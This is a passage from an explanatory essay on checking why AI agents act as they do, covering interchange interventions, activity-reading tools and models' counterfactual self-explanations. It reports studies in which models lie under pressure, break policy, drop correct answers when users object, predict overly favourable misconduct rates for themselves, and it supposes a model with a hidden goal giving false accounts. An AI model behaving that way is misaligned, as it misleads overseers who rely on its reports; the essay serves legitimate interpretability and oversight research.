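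Toy networks may exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This network is still far from a language model, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

### With a flexible enough map, almost any algorithm fits

An alignment can also manufacture the match it is supposed to detect. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible map between a network's internal activity and an algorithm's variables, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it. They consider only swaps of states that real inputs can produce, as in most experiments, and make these assumptions:

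- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer's activity still contains the whole input, a complicated enough map can compute from it what the algorithm would output after a swap, then put the network into whatever state produces that output. The map has then done the computation, so the match reveals little about the network.

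Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used a task in which a language model must complete sentences like "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave the book to" with the right name. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, it reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. It also fitted two small trained models that couldn't do the task.

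The obvious reply is to restrict the map. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations and similar linear maps, on the assumption that networks encode concepts as directions in their activity. In the experiments with names, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, as one would expect if the method detects something real. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts in other ways, and recommend linear maps only when there is reason to think the concept is encoded linearly. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) keeps to linear maps partly for this reason. Linear maps also let researchers compare the size of each edit with the changes that ordinary swaps produce.

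Held-out tests are a better safeguard, because they don't depend on knowing how the network encodes the concept. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. For the watched agent, researchers could fit the map on coding tasks with a notice in English, then test it on office tasks with one in Welsh. They could also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits the untrained copy just as well, the fit isn't evidence of what training produced.

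It also matters where an abstraction fails. If swaps match the algorithm 95% of the time, the failures could be scattered at random, or they could include every task that gives the agent access to customers' money. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for sets of inputs in which the abstraction holds for every pair of inputs. An investigator could then rely on the abstraction for a run whose input belongs to one of these sets and leave the question open for other runs.

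A less strict reply is to accept several explanations as long as each one predicts behaviour and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues take this position seriously, and it works well for some purposes. If every good explanation implies that the agent would have carried on, an investigator doesn't need to choose between them. If the explanations disagree, the investigator can report the range of answers, as with bounds from test data.

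But control is not enough to explain a particular run. A swap can activate a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs, changing the agent's behaviour through a mechanism that played no part in the original decision. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, says that copying internal states assumes, among other things, that there are no such pathways and that the components under study account for all the causal routes to the behaviour. It says researchers should state these assumptions, which many papers leave out.

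### Do current tools improve predictions?

Some newer tools only read a model's internal activity and describe it in words. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these descriptions help predict how changing the prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

They first built an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt and samples new responses. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. This is an average effect, but it is large enough to support strong conclusions about individual runs. The formula for the probability of necessity implies that, ignoring sampling error, at least 96% of the errors would not have occurred with the neutral names.

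The researchers then showed other models a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could use one of three tools that read the first model's internal activity. None of the tools improved predictions by models from any of the three families tested. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's output included the link in only 0.6% of cases.

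The same kinds of tools have helped uncover quirks that researchers deliberately trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a quirk shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt itself. They did not let the predictors change the model's internal state, since that would come close to running the experiment. The result therefore counts against inferring a causal model from a network's activity, but not against interchange interventions.

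### Asking the model

Language models readily explain their decisions, and their explanations often imply counterfactuals. If a model refuses a loan and its explanation is that the applicant's income was too low, the explanation implies that the model would have approved the loan for someone with a higher income. Researchers can check this by changing the income and running the model again.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) let the models choose the changes. They asked each of seven open models a question, asked it to revise the question so that its answer would change to a specified alternative, and then gave it the revised question in a new conversation. The main experiments used temperature zero, so the new answer also showed how the model would have answered the revised question in the original run, apart from rounding differences.

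The revised text produced the intended answer in 42% to 99% of cases for sentiment in film reviews, depending on the model, and in 0% to 13% for school mathematics problems. In one case, a model had to change a problem so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the new version was 22, and the model itself answered 26.

The mathematics results partly reflect poor arithmetic rather than poor self-knowledge. When the model could still see the earlier conversation, success on these problems rose to between 17% and 86%, probably because the conversation contained the target answer. Anyone who checks a model's account of itself should therefore use a new conversation.

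A revision can also succeed without revealing much. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used questions simple enough that they could test every possible input, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000, so they knew the smallest change that would flip each answer. When they asked seven models for any change that would flip the answer, the changes worked 97% of the time on the income task, but they were usually much larger than necessary. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave it the maximum size and number of rooms in 46% of cases. These answers show that o3 predicts high prices for very large houses, but not where its prediction crosses $1.5 million. When the models were asked for the smallest possible change, success on the income task fell to 36%, because most of the changes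 were too small.

Scale seems to help, since *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models are better at making edits that change their own decisions. It also finds that models prompted to base the edit on their reasons made smaller, more human-looking edits that were less likely to change the decision, so a plausible explanation is not necessarily accurate.

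### Do models know something that observers don't?

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make and explain decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

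(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the score would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne, Kang and colleagues take this as a sign of self-knowledge.

Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle that it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

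Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict how often they will misbehave in different situations, which is closer to what safety testers need to know. Their nine evaluations covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking company policy and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with the differences in a model's behaviour between situations, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

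| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's statement about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's statement about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's statement about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' statements about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

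The models seem to have been describing a typical AI assistant rather than themselves. Their predictions about themselves were also too favourable. When given a description of a situation and asked about harmful behaviour, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the evaluation where users objected, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer on any subject. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that nobody should be reassured when a model says it would not do something.

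These results are compatible with the positive ones because they concern different tasks. A model's explanation of its decision about one patient helps an observer predict its decisions about very similar patients, but a rate of misconduct depends on behaviour across many situations. A model's account is therefore better evidence about why it gave a particular answer than about what it would do in a situation it has not faced.

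It is less clear whether the models have special access to their own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained both on the data about each model, and the other model's predictions were as good as the model's predictions about itself. The outside explainers in the study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues had no such training, so they may have done worse because they lacked data about the model they were explaining.

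Training can nevertheless make a model's predictions about itself more useful. The models that Karvonen and colleagues trained also got better at predicting their own behaviour on kinds of prompts that were not in their training data. But Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behaviour changed that behaviour, so its predictions partly described the model as it was before training. Developers who use this method have to measure the behaviour again afterwards.

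### Checking the accounts against behaviour

An abstraction depends on assumptions about how the network encodes its variables and whether that encoding holds in new situations. A model's own account depends on the model having accurate information about what drives its behaviour and reporting it honestly. Developers can test either by using it to predict the results of new prompt edits before running them. The predictions should be more accurate than guesses based on how other models behave, because a correct statement about AI assistants in general is no evidence of insight into this one. If developers have logged the sampler's noise, they can also check predictions about individual runs by replaying those runs with the same noise.

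Predictions about beliefs are harder to check. Removing the notice may leave the belief in place, and editing the internal state tests the belief only if the researchers have found the right state. If the model's own account and an abstraction differ on why the agent stopped, editing the prompt may not show which is right.

The checks also can't cover situations that developers can't stage, which are often the ones they most want explained. Joshi and colleagues point to studies in which features that researchers had found inside networks stopped working when the data changed. A model with a hidden goal could describe itself accurately in every test and still give a false account when it mattered. Karvonen and colleagues argue that when a tool's answer can't be checked, for example on whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it, people have to judge the tool by its record on questions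 with known answers. On the questions they used, the three tools they tested did no better than reading the transcript.
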